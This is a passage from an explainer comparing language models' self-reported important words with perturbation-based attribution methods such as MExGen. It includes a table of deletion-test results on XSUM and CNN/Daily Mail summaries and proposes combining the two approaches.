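The grading method doesn't establish that the chosen words caused the original decision. In "a very good film", replacing "very" with "barely" reverses the sentiment, although "good" made the review positive. Tan and colleagues didn't include random words or a masking method for comparison. They ruled out LIME and SHAP because these methods need 100 to 1,000 calls per text.

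Monteiro Paes and colleagues did make the comparison for summaries. They numbered the parts of an article and asked the model to list the most important ones. The table gives the area under the curve as they removed the top-ranked parts, where higher is better.

| Model and articles | Output tracked | MExGen | Model's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3, XSUM | Log-probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
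| Granite-3.3, XSUM | Text similarity | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | Text similarity | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| Granite-3.3, CNN/Daily Mail | Log-probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Granite-3.3, CNN/Daily Mail | Text similarity | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | Text similarity | 14.1 | 13.5 |

MExGen did best every time, but deletion tests like this one favour scores computed by deleting text. DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, came close on one dataset. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may describe their decisions better.

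The two approaches work well together. A user can ask the model for five important words and then mask only those. Five words can be masked in 32 combinations, so if the interface returns label probabilities, 32 calls give the words' exact scores with the rest of the text left in place. Adding a few words that the model did not name would show whether it missed any important ones.
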